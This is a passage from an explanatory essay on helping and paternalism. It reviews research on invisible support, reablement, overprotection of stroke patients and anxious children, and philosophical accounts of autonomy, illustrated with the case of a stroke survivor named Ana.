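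He expected the lower-status group's response to depend on whether its members see the difference in status as fair and permanent. Those who do can accept a full solution without much harm to their pride. Those who think the difference is unfair and could change will tend to refuse one, because accepting it would be like admitting that they belong in the lower position. If they badly need help, they may ask only for the tools to solve the problem themselves, or accept help only from someone they can help in return.

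In 2002 Nadler acknowledged that nobody had yet tested these predictions directly. He and Samer Halabi then ran four experiments, published as *Intergroup helping as status relations* (2006). In the first, people in artificial laboratory groups reacted badly to help from the higher-status group when the difference in status seemed unstable. In the last, which used competing high schools, students sought the least help from the higher-status school when they identified strongly with their own school, thought the ranking could change, and the help available was a full solution.

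Stereotypes can also affect which kind of help people expect. *Gendered Help* describes studies in which female students who failed at a subject associated with men could expect others to give them answers instead of tools, and to judge their abilities harshly. If a girl who struggles with physics keeps getting solutions while a boy gets explanations, she will learn less physics, which will seem to confirm the stereotype.

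These experiments concern groups, and Nadler expected group membership to matter only when people are thinking about it. Ana and her helper may see each other simply as two people. But if she has started to divide people into those who help and those like her, she may refuse help she needs, and a helper could easily mistake this for stubbornness or poor judgement about her arm. She might accept the same advice from someone else who has had a stroke, or from the helper himself if he sometimes asked her for advice about his garden.

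### Support that people don't notice

If visible help can suggest that someone is not coping, help that the person does not notice should avoid this. In 2000 Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler tested this with 68 couples in which one partner was about to take the New York bar examination, which qualifies people to practise law. Each day for about a month, the examinee recorded in a diary whether they had received emotional support, and their partner recorded whether they had given any.

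The examinees' moods improved most after days when their partner reported giving support but the examinee noticed none. After days when they did notice support, they tended to feel more depressed. One explanation is that a partner who says "you poor thing, let me make you some tea" also reminds the examinee that there is something to worry about. But partners probably give the most obvious support on the worst days, so the bad mood may have caused the support. Bolger and his colleagues controlled for the examinee's mood the day before but couldn't rule this out.

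Bolger and David Amarel tested this in experiments published in 2007. Women waited with another student, who was secretly working with the researchers, before giving a speech. The student either supported the woman directly or gave the same help indirectly so that it would go unnoticed, for example by making a remark to the experimenter that the woman could overhear. Indirect support made the women less upset about the speech than direct support or none. Direct support did no good or made things worse, and the researchers traced this to the women feeling less able to cope after receiving it.

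Help that people notice can still benefit them. In a further analysis of couples facing the bar examination, Marci Gleason and her colleagues found that on days when people received support, they tended to be in a worse mood but also to feel closer to their partner. In 2009 Natalya Maisel and Shelly Gable found that both visible and invisible support were beneficial when the partner was responsive, meaning that they understood and cared about what the other person needed. Otherwise, neither helped much.

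Most of this research concerns comfort and advice before a stressful event, so we should be careful about applying it to physical tasks. For Ana, the equivalent would be a helper putting her shirt on the chair before she wakes up, with the weak arm's sleeve on top, so that she dresses herself and gets the credit.

But she also learns less about what she can do. If she doesn't know that the shirt's position matters, she may fail the first morning a different helper comes, and blame her arm. She also can't refuse help she doesn't know about. He could solve both problems by telling her once how he lays out the shirt, and she would probably soon stop noticing it.

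### Care that encourages people to do things themselves

If taking over people's tasks does harm, care that encourages people to do more for themselves should leave them more capable. Researchers have tested this in hospitals, where patients often lose abilities for reasons other than the illness itself, such as spending a week in bed.

*A randomized trial of care in a hospital medical unit* (1995) randomly assigned 651 patients aged 70 or over in an Ohio teaching hospital to usual care or to a special unit that aimed to keep people independent. The unit had handrails, uncluttered corridors, and large clocks and calendars. Staff followed procedures for preventing disability, started planning each patient's return home, and closely reviewed medicines and treatments for harmful effects. The researchers compared how many of five basic activities patients could do on their own at admission and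 at discharge: bathing, dressing, using the toilet, getting from bed to chair, and eating.

| At discharge | Special unit | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 21% | 13% |
| Better | 13% | 11% |
| Unchanged | 50% | 54% |
| Worse | 7% | 13% |
| Much worse | 9% | 8% |
| Went to a long-term care institution | 14% | 22% |

About 34 per cent of the patients in the special unit improved, compared with 24 per cent of the others. Twenty-four patients died in each group. Length of stay and hospital charges were similar, which weakens the common excuse that letting patients do things for themselves takes too long.

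The special unit changed many things at once, so we cannot say how much of the gain came from nurses waiting while patients washed themselves. For example, a patient who stops taking a drug that makes her dizzy may walk to the toilet without any change in how people help her. The gain did not grow after patients left. Among those who went home, about 10 per cent of each group entered a long-term institution within three months.

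In 2000 Steven Counsell and his colleagues reported a larger trial of the same kind of unit, with 1,531 patients in a community hospital. The groups did not differ in what patients said they could do at discharge, but fewer patients in the special unit had either lost abilities or entered a nursing home (34 per cent, compared with 40 per cent). This suggests a benefit that is real but smaller than in the first trial.

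Reablement applies a similar idea in people's own homes. For a limited period, usually a few weeks or months, a team works with an older person towards goals she helped choose, such as making her own lunch. Home-care staff coach her through tasks they would otherwise do for her.

In 2016 Andy Cochrane and his colleagues published a systematic review of reablement trials in the Cochrane Library. Only two trials met their criteria, an Australian one with 750 participants and a Norwegian one with 61. Nine to twelve months after the start, people who had received reablement were slightly better at everyday activities, by 0.30 standard deviations, but this figure came from only 249 people. The reviewers found no clear effect on deaths or unplanned hospital admissions, and rated the quality of the evidence very low.

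In the Norwegian trial, by Hanne Tuntland and colleagues, participants rated how well they performed activities they had picked as important, and how satisfied they were with their performance. Those who received reablement rated both higher. Tests of physical function showed no clear difference. People may have found better ways of doing the things they cared about without becoming any stronger, which is roughly what Baltes meant by compensation.

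Clients do not always benefit when staff stop taking over. A Dutch team that included Teuni Rooijackers and Silke Metzelthin trained home-care staff to encourage clients to do daily tasks themselves. In results published in 2021, the trained staff's clients spent as much time sitting as clients of untrained teams. Home-care staff may visit for only half an hour a day, so even a complete change in how they help someone dress leaves most of that person's day unchanged.

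Some people can also regain little capacity. In *An Experiment in the Rehabilitation of Nursing Home Patients*, Kelman described an early attempt to rehabilitate disabled people on public assistance in New York nursing homes. He concluded that they had extremely limited potential to improve in self-care. A helper therefore has to find out whether a particular person could do a task or learn to.

Services also have a reason to be too optimistic about reablement, because it can save them money. The Australian trial reported that people needed less continuing care afterwards. That could mean they had become more capable, but some may now spend an exhausting hour getting dressed because nobody comes. Counting care visits won't distinguish these outcomes, so researchers have to ask people how they are managing and whether they wanted to manage alone.

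### When taking over is right

Taking over is plainly right in an emergency, such as when Ana's sleeve catches fire on the stove. It is also right when she might miss a deadline she cares about, such as a train to her granddaughter's wedding. Practice can wait a day, and she is unlikely to think less of herself if the reason is obvious. The risk is that the helper keeps doing the task after the emergency has passed. A daughter who took over the cooking in the week after the stroke may still be cooking a year later because nobody reconsidered it.

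Exhaustion is harder to judge because helpers cannot see it. Fatigue is common after a stroke, and Ana may be able to fasten a shirt at nine in the morning but not at six in the evening, after physiotherapy. A helper who saw her do it in the morning might think she isn't trying in the evening. Ana is the better judge of how much strength she has left and what she wants to use it for. The helper can also do part of the task, such as fastening the cuff on her good arm, which she would have to do with her weak hand, and leave the rest to her.

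People can also want to be rid of a task. Many people who could learn to do their own accounts pay someone else to do them, without being thought helpless. Disabled and old people should have the same freedom, but helpers often expect them to prove their independence by doing things that other adults would happily delegate. If Ana no longer wants to do up buttons, she could reasonably switch to pullovers or have a helper do the buttons up for her.

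Delegating does have a drawback if Ana might later want the task back. Suppose her daughter takes over her bank letters, to the relief of both of them. Three years later the daughter moves abroad, and Ana no longer knows which bills she pays or how to get into the account. She could have avoided this without doing the paperwork herself if her daughter had written down the passwords and gone through the accounts with her twice a year.

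## Overprotective care by parents, partners and relatives

Three months after her stroke, Ana wants to walk to the bakery at the end of her street, and her daughter insists on coming too. Overprotection is help or restriction beyond what a person's actual abilities and risks call for, so whether the daughter is overprotective depends on how likely Ana is to fall. Her insistence could be right in March and overprotective in June if Ana's risk of falling has dropped by then.

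Overprotection can involve control, but people also control others for reasons unrelated to protection. Ana's son might press her to stay at home because he wants her to look after his children. Generosity can also exceed what she needs, as when a neighbour brings her bread every morning because he likes her. Her daughter walks with her in case she falls. If a physiotherapist convinced all three that Ana's balance was perfect, the son would still want a babysitter and the neighbour would still bring bread, but the daughter would have no reason to come along unless she enjoyed the walk.

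Overprotection doesn't require pressure either. Ana may welcome her daughter's arm because she, too, believes she would fall without it. If they are both wrong about her balance, Ana gives up walks she could have taken alone, and neither of them discovers the mistake.

### Who knows what she can do?

To show that someone is overprotected, we have to know how much protection they need, and the people best placed to judge often disagree. Ana knows how steady her legs feel, but she may overestimate or underestimate her balance, and some strokes leave people unaware that an arm is paralysed. Her daughter sees her every day, though mostly when someone is helping her. The physiotherapist can test her balance, but on a clinic's flat floor rather than an icy pavement. Even if all three agreed on the chance of a fall, they might disagree about whether the walk was worth it.

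The University of Cincinnati's *When Couples Disagree on Stroke Recovery, One Partner Can Suffer* (2014) describes research in which spouses rated stroke survivors' recovery as worse than the survivors did, and this disagreement predicted symptoms of depression in the spouses. McCarthy, one of the researchers, gives the example of a wife who believes she can still drive and a husband who believes she can't. The ratings alone can't show which of them is right. He may be worried because she overrates her ability, or he may underrate it because he is depressed.

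Letting people try a task can settle disagreements about whether they can do it. Shachnai, Belluck and Leonard (2025), in *Parents underestimate young children's abilities which may undermine their parenting practices*, asked 100 American parents how much of various tasks their four- or five-year-old could do without physical help. One task was putting on hockey gear, which the children had never worn. In the laboratory, children of that age had completed 99 per cent of the steps with only spoken guidance. For everyday tasks such as buttoning a shirt, the researchers compared parents' estimates with standards set by early-childhood specialists. Across all the tasks, the estimates were about 20 percentage points too low.

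In a second study, 30 parents predicted how their own children would do at putting on the gear and solving puzzles, then watched them try. The parents again guessed too low. Those who expected less had slower children, so parents could tell roughly who would struggle, but they underestimated how often struggling children would succeed. Asked afterwards whether they had learned anything, 40 per cent said their child was more capable than they had realised.

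Almost every child could finish these tasks, so nearly any wrong guess by a parent had to be too low. Earlier studies, using simpler tasks such as counting objects, found that parents often overestimate preschool children. Parents may therefore be less pessimistic in general than the hockey gear results suggest.

Most researchers can't compare protection with ability in this way, so they use questionnaires. One for parents includes the statement "I accompany my child on all outings". A mother who strongly agrees may be overprotective, or she may live beside a motorway. Her score measures how much she protects her child, but not whether that is more than the child needs. In studies of ill adults, researchers usually ask the patients whether others help them unnecessarily or restrict them too much. Their answers take need into account, but only as the patients see it.

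### Partners and relatives of people who are ill

The psychologists Suzanne Thompson and A. Sobolew-Shubin published two papers in 1993 on adults who feel overprotected by people close to them. According to a research grant summary on Grantome, feeling overprotected is associated with depression in people who have had strokes or cancer. Katherine Joekes and colleagues reported in 2007 that heart patients who felt overprotected had a lower quality of life.

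Thompson and other colleagues later investigated what makes stroke patients feel overprotected. They interviewed patients and the relatives who cared for them, then filmed each pair doing four tasks together. Patients who felt overprotected tended to have carers with a more controlling style, more negative emotion and more resentment. The researchers found no evidence that these carers helped more than others did, as would be expected if too much help made patients feel overprotected.

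So if Ana complains that her daughter fusses, she may mind her daughter's tone more than the number of cups of tea. The finding also makes overprotection harder to measure. A resentful carer may restrict a patient to save herself trouble, and the patient may report this as overprotection even though the carer isn't trying to protect anyone.

Norris, Stephens and Kinney (1990) also found that stroke patients with more problems in their families had adjusted less well, while family support was unrelated to how well the patients were doing. The study covered 47 older people who had left hospital, and allowed for how ill each had been at discharge.

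The largest studies concern older people who are losing their sight. Verena Cimarolli and her colleagues interviewed 584 people who had applied to a vision rehabilitation agency. Those who felt more overprotected had adapted less well to the loss and felt less able to manage their daily lives. They also tended to be more disabled and to receive more practical help.

The team interviewed the same people three times over a year and found that they felt more overprotected over time but did not receive more practical help. Perhaps they had learned to manage better while their relatives kept giving the same amount of help, which was now too much. Or they may have become less patient with it.

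None of these studies can show that overprotection makes ill people worse. Someone who is more disabled gets more help and has more reason to be unhappy, and a depressed patient may take an ordinary offer of help as an insult. Researchers can adjust for disability, but only as well as they can measure it.

Experiments with ill adults and their families are scarce, but one shows how to change a partner's estimate of what a patient can do. In 1985 C. Barr Taylor, Albert Bandura and their colleagues gave 30 men a treadmill test about three weeks after a heart attack. Ten of the wives did not see the test, ten watched it, and ten watched it and then walked on the treadmill at the workload their husbands had reached. Only the wives who tried the treadmill became about as confident in their husbands' hearts as the husbands were.

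Watching may have failed to reassure the wives because a sweating, breathless man can look as if he is in danger. The experiment was small, and a wife who reports more confidence on a questionnaire may still tell her husband not to carry the shopping.

### Parents and anxious children

Research on overprotective parents has concentrated on anxiety. The psychologist Ronald Rapee suggested that parents who protect a child too much convey that the world is dangerous and deprive the child of chances to learn that they can cope.

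In 2007 Bryce McLeod, Jeffrey Wood and John Weisz pooled 47 studies and found that parenting as a whole accounted for only about 4 per cent of the differences in children's anxiety, but the amount of autonomy parents granted accounted for about 18 per cent. Warmth accounted for less than 1 per cent. A year later, Corine van der Bruggen, Geert Jan Stams and Susan Bögels pooled studies of parental control and found a moderate link with children's anxiety, of 0.58 standard deviations.

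Researchers have also asked students and other young adults about "helicopter parents", who hover over their children and solve problems for them. Julia Vigdal and Kolbjørn Brønnick reviewed 38 such studies in 2022. Most found that people with helicopter parents had more symptoms of anxiety or depression, but few of the studies could show whether the parenting or the symptoms came first.

#### Do anxious children draw more protection?

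Parents will probably protect a boy who cries at the school gate more than one who runs in. If so, his anxiety could be a cause of their protectiveness rather than a result of it.

Some evidence supports this. Van der Bruggen and her colleagues found almost no link between parents' own anxiety and how controlling they were (0.08 standard deviations). If parents' anxiety caused most of their control, the link should have been stronger.

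Thalia Eley and her colleagues studied twins to see how children influence their mothers' control. They watched 530 eight-year-olds, from 265 pairs, each drawing with their mother on an Etch A Sketch, a toy with one knob for drawing up and down and another for drawing sideways. Mothers treated identical twins more alike than non-identical twins. Because a mother's own genes are the same with both twins, this difference points to the children's genes. Eley's team attributed 63 per cent of the variation in maternal control to genetic differences between the children. The link between high anxiety and maternal control was also mainly genetic, which suggests that anxious children lead their mothers to be more controlling.

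Protection that begins as a response to a child's fear can still prolong the fear. When a girl freezes in a shop and her mother answers the shopkeeper for her, the mother is reacting to the fear, but she also prevents her daughter from finding out that she could have answered.

Studies that follow children over time can separate these influences to some extent. Jennifer Hudson and Helen Dodd assessed children at about four and again at about nine. Children whose mothers had been over-involved at the first assessment were more anxious at the second, even after the researchers allowed for their earlier anxiety. The anxiety measured at four therefore can't fully explain the link. But a mother might have noticed a timidity that the first assessment missed, and that timidity could have led to both her behaviour and the later anxiety.

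#### Telling mothers how to behave

Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding how parents behave. De Wilde and Rapee, in *Do controlling maternal behaviours increase state anxiety in children's responses*, randomly assigned the mothers of 26 children aged 7 to 13 to be more or less controlling while the child prepared a practice speech. Children of the more controlling mothers were more anxious when they later faced the task alone. However, the instructions also encouraged mothers to convey how capable or incapable their child was, so the children may have been reacting to that message instead of the control.

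Thirlwall and Creswell (2010), in *The impact of maternal control on children's anxious cognitions, behaviours and affect*, removed that message and studied younger children, aged four and five. They used videos to train 24 mothers in two different ways of helping their child prepare a short talk. In the controlling version, the mother sat close, gave frequent instructions and drew on the child's paper. In the other, she sat back, let the child come up with ideas and helped only when asked. Each child prepared for ten minutes under each version, and half the children had the controlling version first. The mothers used neither guilt nor threats, so their controlling behaviour was closer to fussing than to the pressure that self-determination theorists usually study.

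The children gave their ratings on five-point scales. On the performance scales, 1 meant "a lot better" than other children and 5 meant "a lot worse". On the fear scale, 5 meant "very scared".

| Average score | Mother held back | Mother was controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Fear before preparing | 1.80 | 2.14 |
| Fear after preparing | 1.80 | 2.57 |
| How well the child expected to do | 1.45 | 2.43 |
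| Anxious behaviour observed during the talk | 2.55 | 2.70 |
| How well the child thought it went | 1.70 | 1.71 |

Children were more scared, and expected to do less well, after their mothers had been controlling. Even then, the average child expected to do better than other children, so the control seems to have made them less boastful without convincing them that they would fail.

The difference in observed anxiety was not statistically significant overall. But children whose mothers described them as more anxious in general behaved more anxiously after a controlling preparation, while less anxious children behaved slightly less anxiously. This fits the idea that overprotection mostly harms children who are already fearful. However, Thirlwall and Creswell had only about 20 children in that analysis, and most were fairly confident to begin with.

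The mothers also showed slightly more disapproval when they were controlling. The results held when the researchers adjusted for this and for how protective each mother usually was, but the mothers may also have changed their tone of voice or shown less affection.

After giving their talks, the children rated themselves equally well in both versions. Thirlwall and Creswell suggest that getting through the talk alone restored their confidence. If so, a few minutes of fussing may do little lasting harm as long as the child still does the task. Overprotective parents often prevent that too, for example by asking the teacher to excuse the child from the talk.

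#### Treating children through their parents

Parents of an anxious child often rearrange family life to spare the child fear. They order for her in restaurants, lie beside her until she sleeps, or stop inviting visitors. Clinicians call this accommodation. It resembles overprotection, but the parents are responding to real fear, even when there is no danger.

Eli Lebowitz and his colleagues at Yale developed a treatment called SPACE that works only with the parents. The parents learn to tell the child that they understand she is frightened and are confident she can cope. They then choose one accommodation, explain to her how they will change it, and reduce it step by step. They change only their own behaviour. A mother might stop answering the shopkeeper for her daughter, but she does not order the girl to speak.

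In a trial published in 2020, Lebowitz's team randomly assigned 124 children with anxiety disorders, aged 7 to 14, to SPACE or to cognitive behavioural therapy, in which the child meets a therapist and practises facing feared situations. The children in the SPACE group improved about as much as the others, although they had no therapy sessions themselves. Their parents also reduced accommodation more than the other parents did.

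The trial is good evidence that parents can help an anxious child by changing their own behaviour, but it had no untreated group. Some of the children would probably have improved anyway, since parents tend to seek treatment when a problem is at its worst. The parents also learned to express confidence, which may have helped as much as withdrawing the accommodation.

An earlier trial by Rapee and his colleagues (2005) randomly assigned the parents of 146 very shy preschool children either to a short course that covered overprotection, among other topics, or to no course. A year later, fewer children in the course group had an anxiety disorder. Random assignment rules out reverse causation, but the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from reducing overprotection.

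### Why caring people protect too much

Even a parent who weighs everything sensibly can overprotect a child. Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *When Bayesians take over*, built a mathematical model of a parent who watches a child attempt a task and must decide, moment by moment, whether to wait or step in. The parent does not know how skilled the child is and lowers her estimate after each failure. It follows from their equations that she should keep waiting as long as

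chance of success × (value if the child does it − value if the parent does it) ≥ cost of another attempt

Suppose Ana is trying to fasten her coat before the walk to the bakery while her daughter watches. The daughter values Ana fastening it herself at 10 and fastening it for her at 6, and she subtracts 1 for each further attempt. She should wait as long as she thinks Ana's chance of success is at least 1 in 4. If she starts as though she had seen Ana succeed once and fail once, her estimate is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after the first failure, 1/4 after the second and 1/5 after the third, when she takes over.

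If she were in a hurry and set the penalty for each attempt at 2, she would take over after one failure. If she started as though she had already seen one success and four failures, she would take over immediately. She would then see no more attempts, so her low opinion of Ana's ability could last for years after Ana had relearned how to fasten a coat.

The researchers compared the model with 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on hockey gear. Parents took over more when they thought their child was less skilled and when a step usually took children longer. Those who thought their child was highly skilled did not take over more on the harder steps. But parents rated the child's skill only after the task, so those who had taken over more may have rated their child as less capable to justify it.

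Random assignment gives stronger evidence about the value parents place on the child's own effort. Before the task, half the parents read that dressing helps children learn to solve problems and gain confidence. They took over less than parents who read that putting on the clothes would help the child enjoy the museum. *Pointing out learning opportunities reduces overparenting* (2024) reports that describing dressing as a learning opportunity, whether big or small, reduced takeovers.

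Hurry probably affects the decision to help more than it should, because parents overestimate how long children take. They guessed that putting on the hockey gear would take 5.5 minutes, but it took 2.8. Ana's daughter may likewise do up the coat because she expects to wait ten minutes, when the wait would be four.

The model leaves out danger, since a failed attempt leads only to lost time and frustration. Ana's daughter fears that Ana will break a hip walking to the bakery. Each time the daughter goes along, her worry eases and Ana gets home safely, so she may conclude that her presence kept Ana safe. She could learn otherwise only by letting Ana go alone. The parents of an anxious child are in a similar position, because answering for the child immediately calms everyone.

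Carers also have reason to fear blame. If Ana falls on the way to the bakery, the whole family will ask who let her go, but probably no one will blame anyone if she gradually loses the strength to walk there because she hardly ever goes out. Her daughter can therefore avoid blame by being too cautious, although Ana may be worse off.

Disapproval can distort people's judgement of danger. In 2016 Ashley Thomas, Kyle Stanford and Barbara Sarnecka asked American adults to judge the risk to children left alone for a short time. The participants thought a child was in more danger when the mother had left to meet a lover than when an accident had kept her away, although the child's situation was the same. So parents have reason to worry about what the neighbours will think. Ana's daughter might find it easier to stay at home if the physiotherapist had told the whole family that Ana was fit to walk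 to the bakery by herself.

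## What it means to help someone respectfully

Suppose Ana has had a stroke, and her doctor prescribes a drug that makes a second one less likely. Ana refuses it because it makes her bruise, so her daughter crushes the tablets into her porridge. Ana never finds out, and she has no second stroke. Because she feels no pressure, her answers to a questionnaire about autonomy in the psychological sense would show nothing wrong.

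Most people would still think the daughter had wronged Ana by giving her the tablets secretly. Overriding someone can be disrespectful even if it makes her better off. A trial could show how many strokes the tablets prevent, but not whether the daughter was entitled to do that.

Respecting a refusal can also leave someone worse off. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes a common view that doctors must respect a patient's autonomous refusal of life-sustaining treatment, even when the treatment would clearly be best for her overall. On this view, a doctor who respects her refusal has treated her properly, even if she dies and he could have saved her.

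### What paternalism is

The daughter's porridge is an example of paternalism, which means interfering with a person or deciding for them, without their consent, for their own good. In *Paternalism*, from the early 1970s, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined it roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for reasons that concern only that person's good. His examples were mostly laws, such as those requiring motorcyclists to wear helmets.

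He later wrote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* that an act is paternalistic when it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented, and the only motive is to benefit them. This wording covers people who don't know what someone is doing to them, such as Ana at breakfast.

Paternalism and controlling help overlap, but either can occur without the other. Ana's son wants her at home as a babysitter, so he is controlling for his own benefit rather than paternalistic. Her daughter is paternalistic but doesn't pressure Ana.

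### Is it wrong only when it backfires?

Consequentialists judge actions by their results. For followers of Jeremy Bentham, who counted only pleasure and pain, making one's own decisions is valuable only as a means to pleasure. On this view, paternalism is wrong only when it does more harm than good.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that interfering with people for their own good usually does harm, because ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and outsiders tend to apply general rules to cases they don't fit. His critic James Fitzjames Stephen replied that nobody had proved that most adults know their interests so well, or pursue them so steadily, that compulsion could never help them. Conly similarly argues in *Against Autonomy*, using evidence from psychology and behavioural economics, that people's choices often defeat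 their own goals, so governments should sometimes stop them from acting on those choices.

A consequentialist can still support a strict rule against paternalism. If we can't tell beforehand which interventions will do good, we may do better by never intervening than by trusting our judgement each time. The parents who underestimated how well their children could put on hockey gear were probably confident in their judgement. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes a version of this argument in which allowing paternalism does more harm in the long run than ruling it out.

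But on this argument, Ana's complaint depends on what usually happens. If her daughter is right about the drug and the secret never comes out, a Benthamite can object to the habit but not to this one breakfast. Other consequentialists count autonomy as good in itself, so Ana loses something even if she never finds out. They must still accept that preventing enough strokes could make up for the loss.

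### Interference and consent

Dworkin noticed that Mill forbade paternalism toward adults outright, although his argument about results supports only a presumption against it. Dworkin found a second argument in Mill that explains the outright ban. Being able to choose is good whether or not one chooses wisely, and someone who coerces an adult for his own good denies his standing as an independent person.

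Dworkin thinks this concern for choice can itself justify some paternalism, because people sometimes choose to have others restrain them. Odysseus knew what the Sirens' song would do to him, so he ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged to be released. Similarly, Ana might ask her helper on Sunday not to let her skip her exercises on Monday, whatever excuse she gives. If he holds her to them, he is carrying out her decision.

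Usually nobody has given such an order. Dworkin therefore asks which restrictions fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own weaknesses. He thinks they would want protection against decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, especially those made in great fear or depression. For some of these he suggests a compulsory waiting period rather than a ban.

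They would also want limits on this power, because they would know how ignorant or malicious lawmakers can be. The authorities would have to prove how serious and how likely the harm was, and to use a less restrictive method if one achieved the same end, even if it was expensive or inconvenient.

Imagined consent is not consent, and whoever imagines it has a lot of freedom in deciding what the person would accept. Dworkin considers a man who knows the risks of driving without a seat belt but finds fastening it too much of a nuisance. Dworkin calls this irrational, partly because the man would change his mind after a bad accident. But most people who leave the belt off never have a bad accident and never regret it. Regret after bad luck is poor evidence that the decision was a mistake, and a relative who relied on it could override almost any risky choice Ana made.

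### Whose decision is it?

Stephen Darwall (2006) argues in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that neither the results of help nor the amount of interference is the main point. When a small child refuses a healthy food, her parents can reasonably consider only her welfare. But they wrong her if she comes home in middle age and they urge her, over her protests, to eat her broccoli.

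Her parents are probably also mistaken about what is good for her, but Darwall argues that they would wrong her even if they were right. An adult has the authority, within limits, to demand that others let her make her own choices, and her parents have failed to recognise that authority.

This makes autonomy a claim that people have on each other, rather than a good to maximise. To adapt one of Darwall's cases, suppose Ana's neighbour is about to start secretly putting tablets in his father's porridge, but would be too shocked to go ahead if he caught Ana's daughter doing the same to Ana. One person is secretly drugged either way. If secrecy were merely a bad thing to minimise, the daughter would have no reason to prefer either outcome. On Darwall's view she must not drug Ana, because Ana has a claim against her in particular.

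In a 2000 essay that Darwall draws on, Seana Shiffrin locates the wrong of paternalism in the helper's motive. A paternalist distrusts someone's judgement about a matter that is properly hers, thinks his own is better, and substitutes it for hers. He need not restrict her liberty. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, recounts Shiffrin's example of someone who refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because he thinks the friend asks for help too often and would gain confidence from doing it alone.

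The bookcase example is a problem for anyone who concludes from the research on learned dependence that helpers should hold back. If Ana asks her helper to dress her and he refuses because he has decided she needs the practice, he is overruling her to promote her independence. He could instead tell her why he thinks practice would help and then do what she asks. Refusing because he is late may be unhelpful, but it isn't paternalistic.

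Shiffrin's account allows a helper to think that she knows better than the person she is helping. Ana's physiotherapist does know more about shoulders than Ana does, which is why Ana sees her. The physiotherapist would wrong Ana if she acted on that confidence by taking over a decision that belongs to Ana.

A helper can disrespect someone even while giving him what he wants. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, imagines Bob, a patient who is competent to make medical decisions and refuses a feeding tube. His surgeon weighs the danger to his health against the distress of forcing the tube on him. She then tells him she has decided against the tube because he doesn't want it, and Bob can fairly answer that the decision wasn't hers to make.

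Groll says that Bob's will should be "structurally decisive", meaning that the surgeon should treat it like an order and stop weighing up what is good for him. The surgeon treated it as only "substantively decisive", the consideration that happened to weigh most. Bob has no tube either way, but if a new sedative made it painless to insert one against his will, a surgeon who was weighing his distress might go ahead.

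### The dignity of risk

In care, these disagreements are often about safety. Robert Perske ran an association for children with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, and toured services in Denmark and Sweden. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the standard term of the time, Perske (1972) argued that American services had taken away some of people's dignity by removing nearly all risk from their lives.

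He described an institution whose staff were searching freezing woods for a lost ten-year-old. Two teenage residents asked to join, had to wait for permission, and then found the boy. Nobody had thought to ask the 75 other teenagers with similar abilities. In Sweden he saw deaf men with intellectual disabilities working on heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so their foreman taught them to watch for it.

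Perske reported what he saw on his travels and gave no accident figures, so we can't tell from his article how many people were hurt. He also had professionals deciding how much risk was right for each person. In Stockholm he admired clubs whose leaders took members on an outing and were then deliberately "called away", so that the members had to manage alone. If the members had not agreed to this, it was paternalism in Shiffrin's sense. Perske's idea has since moved closer to Darwall's. According to the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas*, recognising people's right to be in risky situations is now basic to the movement for disabled people's self-determination.

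### Supporting a decision or making it

Someone who finds decisions difficult may need help making them. In surrogate or substitute decision-making, another person decides for her. In supported decision-making, others explain the options, talk through the risks or help her express what she wants, and then she decides.

Article 12 of the UN disability convention guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interpreted the article in *General Comment No. 1 on Equal Recognition Before the Law* (2014), declaring that disability must never be grounds for denying someone legal capacity and calling on states to replace substitute decision-making with support for people's own decisions.

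Many countries have stopped short of that and improved substitute decision-making instead. For example, under Britain's Mental Capacity Act, people who decide for others should involve them and find out their wishes, feelings and values. Barclay uses Groll's distinction to explain why this is still not supported decision-making. Groll's second example is Carl, who also refuses a feeding tube but lacks the capacity to make medical decisions. Carl gets what he wants, but only because his surgeon decides that forcing him would do him more harm than good.

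Barclay then argues that supporting people's decisions is sometimes the less respectful course. Some people with profound disabilities may be unable to form a decision about, say, an operation. If a man who doesn't speak turns his head away when a nurse shows him a picture of a hospital, his supporters might report that he has refused surgery, when he may have been frightened, bored or looking at the window. Barclay thinks that treating such reactions as decisions can suggest that these people lack rich inner lives, or that their lives matter less than other people's.

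Bach and Kerzner, in a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, set a very low bar for legal capacity. A person only has to express her will or intention in ways that at least one other person can reasonably describe as meaningful. This includes many people whom courts have put under guardianship, but it depends heavily on the interpreter. A devoted sister may understand gestures that baffle a doctor, or she may read her own wishes into them. If nobody can interpret a person's will, someone else is making the decision, even if it is officially called support.

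### Four conditions

These authors disagree about the most basic reason paternalism is wrong, but a helper could satisfy most of them by meeting four conditions. None of the authors lists the conditions in this form.

1. The person's decision settles matters that are theirs.
2. The helper does not replace their judgement with his own.
3. The helper influences them only through reasons they could inspect.
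4. They can refuse the help or end it.

The idea that a person's decision can settle a matter, rather than count as one consideration among others, comes from Darwall and Groll. It applies only within limits. For example, Ana can decide whether to have a bath, but she can't decide that her helper must work on Sundays.

Shiffrin's bookcase example shows why it isn't enough to let people's decisions stand. A helper can leave every decision to Ana and still steer her by mentioning only the options he approves of, or by withholding help in order to improve her.

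The demand for reasons comes from Dworkin's discussion of lies and nudges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A nudge changes how someone presents a choice without removing options or making them much more costly. In one experiment, office workers paid for more of their coffee when a painting of eyes hung above the machine, and most who were asked had not noticed it or connected it with paying. Dworkin suggests that a hidden influence limits a person's autonomy if she would reject it once she knew about it, and it would then stop working. Some nudges pass this test easily. For example, telling people that a default option in end-of-life care had been chosen because it usually works did not weaken its effect.

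Dworkin's original concern with interference implies that people should be able to refuse or stop help. Odysseus is the exception, since he couldn't end the help while the Sirens were singing. But he had set its terms himself, and it lasted only until the ship had passed.

#### Unnoticed support

Unnoticed support is a hard case for these conditions, because people can't refuse help they don't know about. But the examples differ in other ways.

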